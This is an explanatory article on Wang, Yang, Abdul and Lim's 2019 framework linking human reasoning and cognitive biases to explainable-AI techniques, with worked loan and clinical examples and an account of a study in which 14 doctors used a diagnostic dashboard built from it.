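# "Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI": the 2019 framework of Wang, Yang, Abdul and Lim

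## What problem did the framework address, and how does it match explanations to reasoning?

Explainable AI (XAI) methods show people why an AI system produced a given output. People need them because most current AI systems learn from data instead of following rules written by people. For example, a bank's lending model may estimate an applicant's risk of default from their income, debts and payment history, and the engineers who trained it often cannot trace how it reached that estimate any better than the applicant can. An XAI method gives them a readable explanation, such as a short rule, a ranking of the inputs that mattered, or a similar past case.

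By 2019 researchers had developed many techniques for explaining AI systems, but designers had little guidance on which to use in a product. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to provide that guidance in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*. They proposed starting with how people reason and where their reasoning goes wrong, then choosing a technique that meets the need. They call each link from a reasoning need or error to a technique a pathway.

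The paper appeared in May 2019 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and the publisher's record lists a corrigendum from that September. Danding Wang, Ashraf Abdul and Brian Lim worked at the National University of Singapore, and Qian Yang at Carnegie Mellon University. Lim had earned a doctorate in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon in 2012, according to the National University of Singapore's *Brian Lim Youliang* page. The framework includes his earlier research on what users ask of smart systems.

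### Three earlier ways of choosing

Some AI researchers had drawn up guidelines from their own experience. They proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the model, or that it should let a person simulate the model by predicting its output for a new case. Wang and colleagues object that nobody had shown why users would care about these properties, and that such aims are too general to guide a designer.

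Researchers in human-computer interaction had asked users what kinds of explanation they wanted from systems such as recommenders and tutoring programs, and sorted the answers into taxonomies. "Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI" objects that these taxonomies rest on varied but limited studies and lack a theory of why people want these explanations. The criticism is partly of Lim's own work, since he wrote one of the taxonomies with Anind Dey.

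A third group had turned to psychology and philosophy, and the framework grew out of their work. Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne had been the most forceful advocate of this approach. The software designer Alan Cooper had argued that programs are often badly designed because programmers design them for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, warned that AI researchers were doing the same with explanations. To check, they went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers that were about explanation, four cited relevant social science and one built its algorithm on it. Fourteen of the 17 presented something that could be tested on people, but only four of those reported data from human behaviour. The sample is tiny, and they offered it as an illustration. However, they had no chance to pick papers that suited their argument,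 because the workshop's organisers had gathered the list from people in the field.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications to find out what social science could offer. It found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, selected from many, and they treat an explanation as part of a conversation, fitted to what the listener already believes. The remaining finding was that "probabilities probably don't matter", meaning that likelihood is important but explanations that give causes work better than those that give statistics.

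Wang and colleagues adopt much of this, but they complain that it was unclear how to turn such findings into features of a particular decision aid for users with particular reasoning goals.

### A map made by argument

Wang, Yang, Abdul and Lim built their framework from an existing review of XAI techniques. They searched philosophy, cognitive psychology and the literature on medical decision-making for related concepts, drew connections, looked for techniques that still lacked a justification, and went back to the literature. They wanted a framework that developers could use, so they did not attempt a comprehensive review.

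A pathway is an argument that a technique ought to help with some kind of reasoning, and no experiment tests it at this stage. *Why these Explanations* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a companion workshop paper by the same four authors, describes starting with existing techniques and asking which theories would justify the need for them. Someone who searches that way will tend to find a justification for whatever is already popular. The method still revealed at least one gap, which concerns the most popular technique.

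The framework has two modules about people and two about AI. The first two cover how people should reason and how they actually reason, including their errors. The other two cover how XAI generates explanations and how it can support reasoning and reduce those errors. The errors are mostly cognitive biases, which are systematic mistakes that arise when a mental shortcut misleads people. Because a bias is a departure from good reasoning, the framework has to describe good reasoning first.

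### How people should reason

People mostly ask for an explanation when something surprises them, though they may also want one when an expected outcome has serious consequences. Following Miller, Wang and colleagues attribute these requests to a wish to learn. People want to narrow an event down to a few causes, and also to form a general picture that lets them predict and control what comes next. Wang and colleagues add more practical goals from AI research, such as finding faults in a system or trusting it only as much as is warranted.

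The framework distinguishes several forms of inference that people can use to get from a question to an answer. A loan application can illustrate them all.

- **Deduction** runs from premises to a conclusion. The bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 40%, this applicant's risk is 55%, so the bank refuses her.
- **Induction** runs from instances to a generalisation. A broker who has watched many applications fail concludes that the bank dislikes missed payments.
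- **Abduction** runs from an observation to its most likely explanation. Given what is in her file, the missed payment is probably what sank the application.
- **Analogy** runs from one case to another. A neighbour with similar finances got the loan, so she should get it too.

(Wang and colleagues define induction as starting from "a single observation or instance", which blurs the line with analogy. They go on to call analogy the weaker form precisely because it uses one instance where induction uses many.)

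The philosopher Karl Popper combined these forms in the hypothetico-deductive model of scientific inquiry. A person notices a problem, forms a hypothesis, deduces what else must be true if it is right, and then looks for evidence that would refute it. Medical schools commonly teach doctors to reason this way. An applicant who suspects the missed payment can do the same. If she is right, people with similar debts and a clean record should get their loans, and a single refusal among them would count against her idea.

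The module also separates causal attribution from causal explanation. An attribution lists factors that influenced an outcome, while an explanation picks out the few that matter to the person asking. To do so, it has to be contrastive, accounting for why one outcome occurred instead of another that the person expected. Miller and colleagues give the example of a Mr Jones who opened a window. "Because he was hot" is useless to a listener wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioner, since being hot would equally explain turning it on. Contrast can also make explaining easier because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out, the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and can leave the other causes unknown.

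A counterfactual explanation states which inputs would have to differ for the output to change. Wang and colleagues think this is more usable than an attribution because it involves fewer factors and gives people a sense of control. Their justification is the principle that manipulating a cause changes its effect. This principle holds for the model's output, but it may not extend to the condition the model is predicting. If the applicant closes an unused credit card and her risk score falls, she has learned what changes the score, but she may be no more able to repay the loan. A doctor using a diagnostic aid has the same problem, because the inputs that changed the prediction may not be what is making the patient ill.

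Finally, the standard rule for choice under uncertainty is expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the bank gains 2,000 when a borrower repays and loses 3,000 when one defaults. It breaks even at a default risk of 40%, because 0.6 × 2,000 equals 0.4 × 3,000. A cut-off like the one above could come from this calculation.

### What an AI system can show

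The second module sorts XAI techniques by the reasoning they support. Probability comes first. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating a belief on evidence:

*P*(default | evidence) = *P*(evidence | default) × *P*(default) ÷ *P*(evidence)

*P*(default) is the prior probability, which is how common the outcome is before anything is known about the case. The left-hand side is the posterior probability, which is how likely the outcome is given the evidence. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and a missed payment appears in the files of 60% of those who default and 10% of those who don't. Then out of 100 borrowers, 12 have a missed payment and default, and 8 have one and repay. The posterior probability of default for someone with a missed payment is 12 in 20, or 60%. An AI system can display any of these figures.

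Another family of techniques relies on similarity. Many models group similar cases, and a system can explain a decision by showing a prototype, a past case typical of an outcome. Users reason from prototypes by analogy, or by induction if they see enough cases. Rules such as "refuse if debts exceed half of income" mark the boundary between groups, and users follow them by deduction.

The most widely used technique is feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the model towards or away from an output. SHAP, a common method of computing these scores, makes them add up from a base value to the model's output. For the applicant, the sum might start at a base value of 20, add 30 for the missed payment and 15 for debts, and subtract 10 for the steady job, for a total of 55. Designers often draw such scores as a tornado plot, a chart of horizontal bars.

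Wang and colleagues also break explanations down into elements (the name and value of an input, an attribution, a clause in a rule, a whole case) and into the structures and charts that display them. This lets a designer notice when two explanations that look different carry the same information, as a sorted list of attributions and a tornado plot do.

The last component is the set of intelligibility queries from Lim and Dey's taxonomy, which are questions a user may ask a smart system. Lim and colleagues restate them for machine learning in general and give "When" a new meaning.

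| Query | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The values the system is working from |
| What Output | The result, and the other results that were possible |
| Certainty | How probable the result is |
| Why | The inputs or rules that led to the result |
| Why Not | What separates the result from the one the user expected |
| How To | The changes that would bring about another result |
| What If | The result for values that the user enters |
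| When | Whole cases in which a given result occurs |

Lim and Dey first found that Why and Why Not explanations were the most effective for understanding and trust. In their later studies, however, users differed in how they found out what a mobile app would do in a new situation. Some asked What If, while others acted the situation out and read the Why explanation. A taxonomy cannot account for this difference. Lim and colleagues claim that the framework can, because it ties the queries to the reasoning a user is trying to carry out.

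### A refused loan

The CHI paper mentions a bank customer who is refused a loan but does not develop the example. Lim and colleagues set out pathways for three goals without using a loan example, but the pathways can be applied to the loan applicant fairly easily.

Her first goal is to find the cause of the refusal. An Inputs explanation lets her scan her own file for anything odd, such as an income with a digit missing. This is slow because nothing directs her attention, but she is free to form her own hypotheses. A Why explanation directs her to the missed payment, which has the largest attribution. A Why Not explanation compares refusal with approval and shows the inputs on which the two differ most. Lim and colleagues prefer rules to attributions for Why Not explanations, since a rule gives the values that would have led to the other outcome.

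She may also want to generalise about how the bank's model treats people like her. One pathway goes through induction and the Certainty query, and it calls for three probabilities: the risk of default among all borrowers (20%), among borrowers who share some feature with her (60% for a missed payment), and in her own case (55%). The other goes through analogy and the When query. The system can show her a typical refused applicant, one who only just got the loan, or one very like her whom the model treated differently.

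The first of these pathways appears to conflict with Miller's finding that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation. If the applicant hears that 60% of people with a missed payment default, she may well object that the figure is about other people and ask why a missed payment makes a difference. But Miller was writing about everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened. The figures are hard to do without when someone has to decide how far to rely on a prediction. The two positions are therefore compatible if designers offer probabilities to help people judge the output and do not expect them to answer "why".

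The third goal is to predict and control. She wants to know whether she will get the loan next year and what she should change. She could deduce the answer from the model's full set of rules, which is tedious if there are hundreds. A How To explanation limited to her own case is shorter, such as "approved if debts fall below 8,000". She could also use What If to enter some figures and see the model's decision.

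Lim and colleagues deliberately leave feature attribution off this list. They write that they know of no explanation based on feature attributions that specifically satisfies the goal of prediction and control, and they call the popularity of attributions "a big gap" in XAI research. For example, her debts contributed 15 points, but this score compares her debts with an average case, so she can't tell from it what would happen if she halved them. If the model penalizes debt more heavily in people with a missed payment, the effect could be much larger or smaller than she would guess.

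This claim seems right for a single list of scores from a complicated model, but too strong as a general statement. If a model simply adds up weighted inputs, an applicant who knows that her debts are 10,000 above average can work out that each thousand adds 1.5 points to her score, and that paying off 10,000 would bring her down to the cut-off. The CHI paper also lists partial dependence plots, which it describes as showing how a feature's attribution varies across the feature's values, and such a chart does support some prediction. Lim and colleagues based the claim on what attributions contain and did not test it on users.

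### The procedure for developers

A short handout, the National University of Singapore's *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, turns the map into a procedure:

1. Consider the users' reasoning goals and likely biases, with the help of a literature review, ethnography or design sessions with the users themselves.
2. Follow the pathways to the explanations that serve those goals or reduce those biases.
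3. Integrate the chosen explanations into a user interface.

In the bank example, the first step takes most of the effort. The applicant wants to know what to change. A loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the model, and may be prone to errors that the applicant is not. They therefore need different explanations of the same model.

The second step takes judgment, because the framework offers three pathways for finding a cause and does not rank them. The published diagram also shows only some of the pathways; Wang and colleagues say that they left out others for brevity. They state that the framework does not address accountability or the detection of bias in a model, so it does not cover an applicant who suspects the bank of discrimination and wants to know whether the decision was justified. They also say that it has little to offer where AI serves as a kind of sensor that labels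 images or detects falls, because the user has no decision to reason through and mainly needs to debug the sensor.

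## How are explanations supposed to correct biased judgement?

The framework's other two modules cover how people go wrong and which explanations might stop them. Wang and colleagues take their material from research on medical diagnosis, where mistakes are common. They rely on an account of how doctors think by Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada. His *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (2009) reports that autopsies have consistently disagreed with the diagnosis made in life in 20% to 40% of cases. The rate for all patients is probably lower, because patients who die and have an autopsy are not typical.

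### Fast and slow diagnosis

The dual process model, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, intuitive and nearly effortless, while System 2 is slow, analytical and tiring. In Croskerry's version, a doctor uses System 1 when the patient's condition fits a familiar pattern, such as a shingles rash, which most doctors recognise on sight. A headache across the whole head could be a migraine, muscle tension, meningitis or bleeding around the brain, so the doctor has to work through the possibilities with System 2. Practice shifts work from System 2 to System 1, so a student who puzzles over a first case of shingles will eventually recognise the rash by reflex.

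Either system can override the other. If the rash crosses the midline of the body, which is unusual for shingles, System 2 can halt the snap diagnosis. But a doctor who knows a sound rule for estimating the risk of a blood clot in the lung may drop it for a hunch. Tiredness weakens System 2's check on System 1, and Croskerry cites a fivefold rise in diagnostic errors among sleep-deprived doctors. He also cites a study of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) in which errors were ten times as common when the patient had no chest pain.

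System 1 relies on mental shortcuts called heuristics. Wang and colleagues want explanations to help people check their thinking when a heuristic misleads them. Croskerry gives this idea some support, since he compares a doctor's stepping back to reflect with the monitoring step that a decision aid forces. However, reading an explanation takes System 2 effort, and an exhausted doctor can manage little of it. The two-system model behind the proposal therefore also gives a reason to doubt that people will use explanations when they need them most.

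Researchers also disagree about whether System 1 causes these errors. Croskerry regards it as the less reliable system, though he cautions that medical reasoning does not always fit neatly into one system or the other. *Dual processing and diagnostic errors*, a review of studies of clinical reasoning, concludes that the two are equally effective. Intuition can be accurate even when it is very fast. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites radiologists who detected abnormalities with around 70% accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second. If the review is right, slowing a doctor down achieves little by itself, and an explanation has to supply something the doctor did not know or had overlooked.

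### Four biases out of more than fifty

Wang and colleagues took four biases, and advice for overcoming each, from *Understanding Decision Making in Critical Care*, Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet's 2015 review of how intensive care doctors make decisions. Croskerry puts the number of known cognitive biases at over 50. Wang's team acknowledge a similar number and say they picked biases for which they could see a role for XAI.

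That selection leaves out errors that a chart is unlikely to fix. Mandell's Merck Manual entry, *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, describes clinicians who assume that an unconscious patient smelling of alcohol is drunk, and so miss dangerously low blood sugar. The error comes from a stereotype, which may stop the doctor from looking further.

It is hard to say how much harm the biases do. Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, had pathologists diagnose skin diseases from digital slides while software checked the order of their actions for signs of eight biases. About half of the diagnostic errors were associated with at least one bias. But the software counted most of these patterns as biases only if the diagnosis was wrong, so the figure cannot show that the biases caused the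 errors. The pathologists also used two of the shortcuts, representativeness and anchoring, appropriately at least as often as they misused them, so a remedy that suppressed the shortcuts would prevent some correct diagnoses too.

Wang and colleagues say that the remedies are not new. Medical educators usually teach them as habits of self-awareness, and Wang and colleagues propose building them into the display as "a crutch". One argument for the change is that *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found no strong evidence that alerting doctors to risky situations and giving them tools against bias reduces errors. The review describes technology that lightens the mental load as more promising. An extra chart, however, could easily add to that load.

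### Representativeness: show contrasting cases

Representativeness bias is the tendency to judge a case by its resemblance to one condition without asking whether another explains it better. For example, a healthy 20-year-old man may have sudden, severe pain in his chest and back, which is the classic picture of an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). But dissections are exceptionally rare in healthy people his age, and Mandell advises considering more likely causes first, such as a collapsed lung.

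Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet advise doctors to compare the patient with prototypes of the condition, and to be suspicious when none matches well. Wang and colleagues would have the AI system support this comparison by showing typical past patients for each diagnosis, ranking them by similarity to the current patient, and marking the features that differ. The system must show contrasting cases, because a doctor who already suspects dissection would only become more convinced by seeing a single dissection case. If the display also shows a patient with a collapsed lung and highlights the differences in age and blood pressure, the doctor has a reason to reconsider.

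There is some evidence that past cases help. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites a study in which doctors diagnosed a skin condition more accurately after seeing a similar case. But the young man might most closely resemble the dissection patients and still probably not have a dissection, because so few people his age do. Prototypes therefore need to come with figures for how common each condition is, which the framework prescribes for a different bias.

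### Availability: show how common the condition is

People tend to overestimate the frequency of events that come easily to mind. Mandell's example is a clinician who recently missed a clot in the lung of a healthy young woman with vague chest discomfort. The clinician then overestimates the risk in similar patients and orders too many scans. Crowley and colleagues defined this bias in a way a computer could detect, as a pathologist wrongly giving a case the same diagnosis as the two cases just before it.

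The remedy is to show the prior probability of each diagnosis. Suppose that 2% of patients on a ward have a certain condition, and that a particular finding appears in 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability for a patient with the finding:

*P*(condition | finding) = (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 14%

In a group of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and 16 of them show the finding. Another 98 show it without having the condition. The finding therefore raises the probability of the condition from 2% to about 14%, but a doctor who has just seen a dramatic case could easily guess much higher. If 20% of the patients had the condition, the same finding would raise the probability to 67%, so the doctor needs to know how common the condition is.

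Wang and colleagues stress that showing how common a condition is differs from showing how certain the system is, since certainty is a posterior probability. A doctor who sees only the 14% can't tell whether it is low because the condition is rare or because the evidence is weak. But a doctor who sees both figures may lower the 14% because the condition is rare, even though the calculation has already allowed for that. The display should therefore state that the 14% already takes into account how common the condition is.

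Wang and colleagues take the prior from the frequency of each diagnosis in the training data. These frequencies reflect the patients at the hospital that supplied the data, so the prior may be wrong for a ward with different patients.

### Anchoring: make the doctor consider being wrong

Mandell describes a 60-year-old man with abdominal pain, nausea and a history of alcoholic pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Another attack is a reasonable first guess, but the man says he has not drunk for years, and his pancreatic enzymes are normal. A doctor who has anchored on the first guess assumes that he is lying or that the laboratory made a mistake, and is slow to discover his stomach ulcer.

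The framework suggests showing feature attributions for multiple diagnoses side by side. Normal enzymes might take 25 points off the risk of pancreatitis and nothing off the risk of an ulcer, so the doctor sees that an ulcer has become more likely relative to pancreatitis. The system can also give a counterfactual rule that shows what would make the leading diagnosis less likely, or run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to test whether the prediction is stable.

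Wang and colleagues present the rules and the sensitivity analysis as ways to do a premortem, which Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet had recommended to doctors. The exercise comes from business. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein has a team assume that its project has already failed and ask what went wrong. A doctor would assume that the diagnosis is wrong and look for the reason. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on the technique thin and notes that Klein's article cites only one piece of research.

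The software also matches the exercise only loosely. In a premortem, the doctor looks for another diagnosis for the same patient, whereas a counterfactual rule describes a patient with different findings. Knowing that pancreatitis would be less likely if the man had no nausea does not explain why he is in pain. The rule can still identify a finding that the prediction depends on, which the doctor can then check. A sensitivity analysis could backfire, because a model can be stable but wrong, and an anchored doctor may take the stability as support for the initial diagnosis. Attributions for several diagnoses seem the best of the three, since they show alternatives that the doctor has stopped considering.

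Psychologists also use "anchoring" to mean the influence of a number someone has just seen on their judgement, and Wang and colleagues define it this way in their table of biases. By that definition, the AI's own risk score can act as an anchor, which is one argument for not showing it straight away.

### Confirmation: show the findings before the diagnosis

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and neglect evidence against it. A doctor who suspects acute coronary syndrome may keep returning to the parts of the patient's history that fit, even after repeated heart tracings and enzyme tests come back normal. Mandell calls this "cherry-picking", and it often makes an anchoring error worse.

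Wang and colleagues connect this bias to the direction in which a doctor reasons. A doctor reasoning forward starts from the findings and works towards a diagnosis, while one reasoning backward picks a diagnosis and then looks for findings that match. Citing research by Vimla Patel and others, they write that experts tend to reason forward and novices backward, and that backward reasoning tends to produce errors. They therefore recommend showing findings, with their attributions, before the predicted diagnoses, whereas designers usually show the prediction and its certainty first and offer details on request. Wang and colleagues also recommend showing prior probabilities, so that the doctor considers more common conditions.

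The evidence against backward reasoning is weaker than this suggests. In 1986 Patel and Groen analysed how seven cardiologists explained a case of bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart. Those who got the diagnosis right reasoned purely forward, and those who got it wrong tended to mix the two directions. But forward reasoning may have been a result of success rather than its cause, since a cardiologist who recognises the disease doesn't need to try out hypotheses.

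Novices, the people whom backward reasoning is supposed to mislead, diagnosed more accurately with it in an experiment by Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999), *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning*. The participants were psychology undergraduates, not doctors, and they diagnosed heart tracings. The forward group listed all the features and then applied rules to reach a diagnosis. The backward group tried to work out the diagnosis first and then looked for features that supported it. The backward group was right 61.3% of the time and the forward group 41.9%. Part of the gap arose because the forward group could no longer see the tracing after listing its features. When they could keep it in view, their accuracy rose to 49.4%, still well below the backward group's 61.9%.

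The framework recommends hypothetico-deductive reasoning to counter confirmation bias, but that method also goes from a hypothesis to the evidence. It differs from faulty backward reasoning only in that the reasoner tries to refute the hypothesis, and changing the order of a display won't make anyone do that. A better reason to change the order is that it lets doctors form their own view before they see the system's diagnosis. Highlighting the findings that count against the doctor's favoured diagnosis would help more with refutation.

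### Misplaced trust: show the inputs and the certainty

A doctor can avoid all four biases and still go wrong by relying on a bad tool. Wang and colleagues class this as a System 2 error and compare it to reasoning carefully from a diagnostic test that the doctor doesn't know is miscalibrated. They propose showing the system's inputs, output and certainty. Suppose an oxygen sensor slips off a patient's finger and the model predicts respiratory failure from the false reading. A doctor who can see the input might notice the mistake. A low certainty would also give the doctor reason not to rely on the prediction.

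The inputs are the stronger part of this remedy, because the certainty figure comes from the same model whose reliability is in doubt. If predictions that the model rates 90% certain come true only 60% of the time, the screen will still show 90%. To detect this error, a doctor needs a record of how often similar predictions were right. But Wang and colleagues say that their framework does not address explanations based on good past performance.

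### Analysis: three tests of the framework's logic

Wang and colleagues describe the prior probability of a diagnosis as "equivalent to SHAP bias", meaning the SHAP base value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines the base value as the model's expected output when none of the inputs are known. The base value is therefore an average of predictions. It equals the prior, which is the frequency of the disease, if the outputs are probabilities and their average matches the true rate in the patients concerned.

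Wang's team used boosted trees, a type of model whose outputs are often not probabilities. According to SHAP's documentation, SHAP by default explains the log-odds of a two-way classifier built with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. The log-odds are the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and averaging them gives a different result from averaging probabilities. If two patients have predicted risks of 50% and 1%, the average probability is 25.5%. Their log-odds are 0 and about −4.6, which average −2.3, equivalent to a probability of only about 9%.

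The difference could change a decision. The finding in the earlier example is eight times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. Given that finding, a doctor who starts from 25.5% should reach a posterior probability of 73%, while one who starts from 9% will reach about 45%. SHAP can also explain probabilities directly if the developer supplies a background sample of patients, but the base value then depends on who is in the sample. Counting the diagnoses in the records is simpler and safer. The advice to show prior probabilities is still sound, and only the suggested source of the number is wrong.

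The remedy for confirmation bias is to show attributions while withholding the prediction, but the attributions can reveal the diagnosis. An attribution always concerns a particular output, and SHAP's documentation specifies a separate set of scores and base value for each one. A chart of the findings that raise the risk of shock shows the doctor that the system is assessing the patient for shock. If the chart includes the base value and every score, the doctor can add them up to get the withheld prediction. Showing charts for all the diagnoses avoids singling one out by name, but the chart with the longest bars will still attract attention.

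Attributions can leak an answer even without a label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) tested methods that compute scores for one chosen class. A second model was given only the highest-scoring inputs, and it predicted the correct class better than it did from the full set. The paper concludes that most of the improvement came from leakage, meaning that the choice of inputs had given away the class. Methods that took account of the whole distribution of predictions did not show the problem. Doctors may be worse than a model at picking up such clues. Still, a designer who wants doctors to think independently should show them the raw findings before the attributions.

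The remedy for misplaced trust is to show the system's certainty, and the remedy for confirmation bias is to delay its prediction. These can conflict, because a statement that the system is 85% certain of shock also reveals the prediction. The software can avoid this by controlling the order. It can show the vital signs and test results, ask the doctor to record some possible diagnoses, and then reveal the prediction with its certainty, the prior probability and the attributions. The doctor loses nothing by the delay, because there is no need to know how far to trust a prediction before seeing it. The software could even show the model's general track record at the start, since it reveals nothing about the patient. On a dashboard that shows everything together, however, the remedies still conflict, because the doctor may read the prediction before considering other diagnoses.

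## What happened when clinicians used a diagnostic tool built from the framework?

To try out the framework, Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic aid for intensive care and watched 14 doctors use it. They trained a working model on real patient records, because doctors cannot reason properly about an invented patient whose vital signs don't fit the diagnosis.

### The tool

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of about 40,000 intensive care patients. The software used 17 vital signs from a patient's first 24 hours and calculated seven statistics for each sign in each of seven time windows, which gives 17 × 7 × 7 = 833 features. The scheme is adapted from Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017). *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* used the whole record and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50% as windows, and its statistics included the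 minimum, maximum and mean. One feature might therefore be the lowest oxygen saturation in the last quarter of the day.

An XGBoost model turned these features into a predicted risk for each diagnosis. The model was multi-label, so it could predict a high risk of several conditions for the same patient. This is necessary in intensive care because 99% of the patients in Harutyunyan's data had more than one diagnosis.

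Wang and colleagues used SHAP to compute feature attributions, LORE to generate counterfactual rules, and a sensitivity analysis. A chart with a bar for each of the 833 features would have been unreadable, so most of the charts grouped the features by vital sign. Grouping can hide conflicts between features. If a low minimum blood pressure adds 20 points to the risk of shock and a normal recent reading subtracts 15, a single bar for blood pressure shows only a 5-point increase.

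Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the model. The best neural network that Harutyunyan and colleagues trained offers a rough guide, although it used data from the patient's whole stay. Given one patient with shock and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with shock 89% of the time. The figure was 78% for heart attacks and 68% for ordinary high blood pressure. If the tool's reliability varied as much between diagnoses, a doctor comparing two risks on the screen would have needed to know which one to trust more.

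Timing is also a problem, because MIMIC-III's diagnoses come from billing codes, which don't show when a condition began. Some patients labelled with shock may have developed it days after the readings given to the model. If the tool was trained on these codes, as seems likely, it would be partly forecasting shock, and a doctor who found no sign of shock in the first day's readings might wrongly dismiss the prediction.

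### A patient with suspected shock

The published screenshot shows a patient with a high predicted risk of several conditions, including a heart attack, diabetes with complications, and shock (a dangerous failure of the circulation). Line charts at the top left show the patient's vital signs over time. The top right shows the predicted risk of each diagnosis, which the paper calls class attribution. Feature attributions for each vital sign are below the risks, and counterfactual rules are at the bottom.

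A doctor following the framework's advice would start with the line charts. She would notice that oxygen saturation and blood pressure are low, and might suspect shock. She would then see from the predicted risks that the model also predicts shock is likely. According to the National University of Singapore handout, the attributions point to the same two vital signs. Finally, she might learn from a rule that the predicted risk would have been low if the patient's systolic pressure had stayed above 100.

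The explanation adds little here, because low blood pressure is one of the main signs of shock and the doctor had already seen it. She would learn more if the longest bar were for something she had overlooked, such as a high temperature, which could lead her to look for an infection.

The screenshot shows all four panels at once, so a doctor who wants to form her own opinion first has to avoid looking at the top right.

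### Fourteen doctors, half an hour each

The doctors were aged 24 to 29 and all worked in advanced internal medicine at one local hospital. Two were senior residents, one was a medical officer, and the others were residents. On average, they had 2.9 years of work experience and had used clinical decision aids for 2.6 years, but they had spent only 2.1 months in intensive care.

Each doctor met with at least two researchers, who explained how to read the dashboard. The doctor then diagnosed one or two patients the researchers had selected, thinking aloud and using as much of the dashboard as they liked. Occasionally the researchers prompted a doctor to consider a particular explanation. A session lasted about 30 minutes, including a consent form, a short survey and the briefing. Three members of the team later sorted the notes into recurring themes.

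In what Wang and colleagues call co-design, the doctors mostly used and commented on explanations that the team had already built, after a pilot with five other clinicians.

### Forming a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

Most of the doctors avoided the AI's prediction until they had a hypothesis. One participant, P13, wanted to work out his own "differentials", or candidate diagnoses, without the system influencing him. He started with the vital signs and their attributions, which is the order the framework recommends.

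The others seem to have been stricter, since Wang and colleagues write that users did not want to see attributions or any other explanation at first. This fits the worry that attributions can reveal the prediction. Wang and colleagues still recommend showing the vital signs and attributions together, before the predicted risks, but the doctors' behaviour better supports showing the vital signs alone.

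P3 was the exception. The AI was accurate on his first case, so on the second he looked at the predicted risks first and then at the attributions, and he reached a wrong diagnosis. Wang and colleagues blame backward reasoning. They don't report whether the AI was also wrong about this patient, so it is unclear whether P3 trusted a bad prediction because the first had been good, or made the mistake despite a correct prediction. They also don't report how other doctors did with the same patient, who may have been hard to diagnose.

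Once they had a hypothesis, the doctors wanted to know what the AI had concluded. If a predicted risk was higher than they expected, they looked for the vital signs that might be responsible and considered whether the readings were valid, often without consulting the attributions. Other doctors began with the attributions. A long bar drew their attention to a vital sign and sometimes led them to consider another diagnosis. When a bar didn't match their expectations, they compared the AI's reasoning with their own.

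In each case the doctors mostly used the explanation to decide which patient data to look at next. A plain chart that highlighted abnormal readings might have helped them just as much, but the study did not include one for comparison.

### Past patients and counterfactual rules

P4, P7 and P14 wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs, whatever their diagnosis. This supports the framework's use of prototypes to counter representativeness bias. But the framework also recommends ranking the prototypes by similarity, and the doctors didn't want a single similarity score because they didn't trust its basis. They preferred to compare the vital signs and attributions themselves, and then see what had been wrong with the earlier patient. Their caution was reasonable, because a score that weights all 17 vital signs equally could rate two patients as very similar even if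 they differ in the one reading that matters.

Some doctors also did a premortem on their first diagnosis. P4 found counterfactuals useful for this "because it's a matter of possibility", even though nobody can change a patient's history. She used them to rank her candidate diagnoses. This partly answers the objection that a counterfactual rule describes a different patient, since imagining different findings can show a doctor how much her diagnosis depends on the patient's actual ones.

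The rules themselves were less popular. They were long, and some doctors found them tedious. One doctor skimmed them for anything unexpected, which suggests that a designer could show only the surprising rules. The software would then have to predict what a doctor expects.

### What the doctors found confusing or missing

P6 noticed that in the attributions for a heart attack, systolic and diastolic blood pressure pushed the risk in opposite directions. This seemed contradictory to P6 because the two pressures usually rise and fall together. More generally, the doctors took the tornado plots to mean that each vital sign affected the prediction independently.

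The opposing bars may have accurately reflected how the model worked. Suppose it had learned that risk increases with the gap between systolic and diastolic pressure. A high systolic pressure widens the gap and might add 8 points, while a high diastolic pressure narrows it and might subtract 5. Wang and colleagues suggest either combining related features or showing how they interact. Combining them would give a single bar of 3 points but hide the model's use of the gap. Showing the interaction is therefore more informative, though it takes longer to read.

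The doctors also wanted information that the model had never used, such as case notes, physical examinations and heart tracings. P7 said that she couldn't diagnose from vital signs alone without "the context of the patient", and so wouldn't really trust the system. Wang and colleagues treat this as a lack of trust that designers can address by giving access to the source data. But P7 had also identified a weakness in the tool that better explanations of its output won't fix. A model that has no data on where the pain is or what the patient has been taking can miss things that a doctor would learn in a minute's conversation.

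Finally, the doctors wanted to know how common each diagnosis was. P7 said this would prompt her to rule out the most common cause but would not settle the diagnosis. The doctors were especially interested in prevalence among patients with the same demographics or vital signs as their own patient. The framework's remedy for availability bias had offered only overall prevalence, so Wang and colleagues recommend adding this more specific figure, which they call conditional prevalence.

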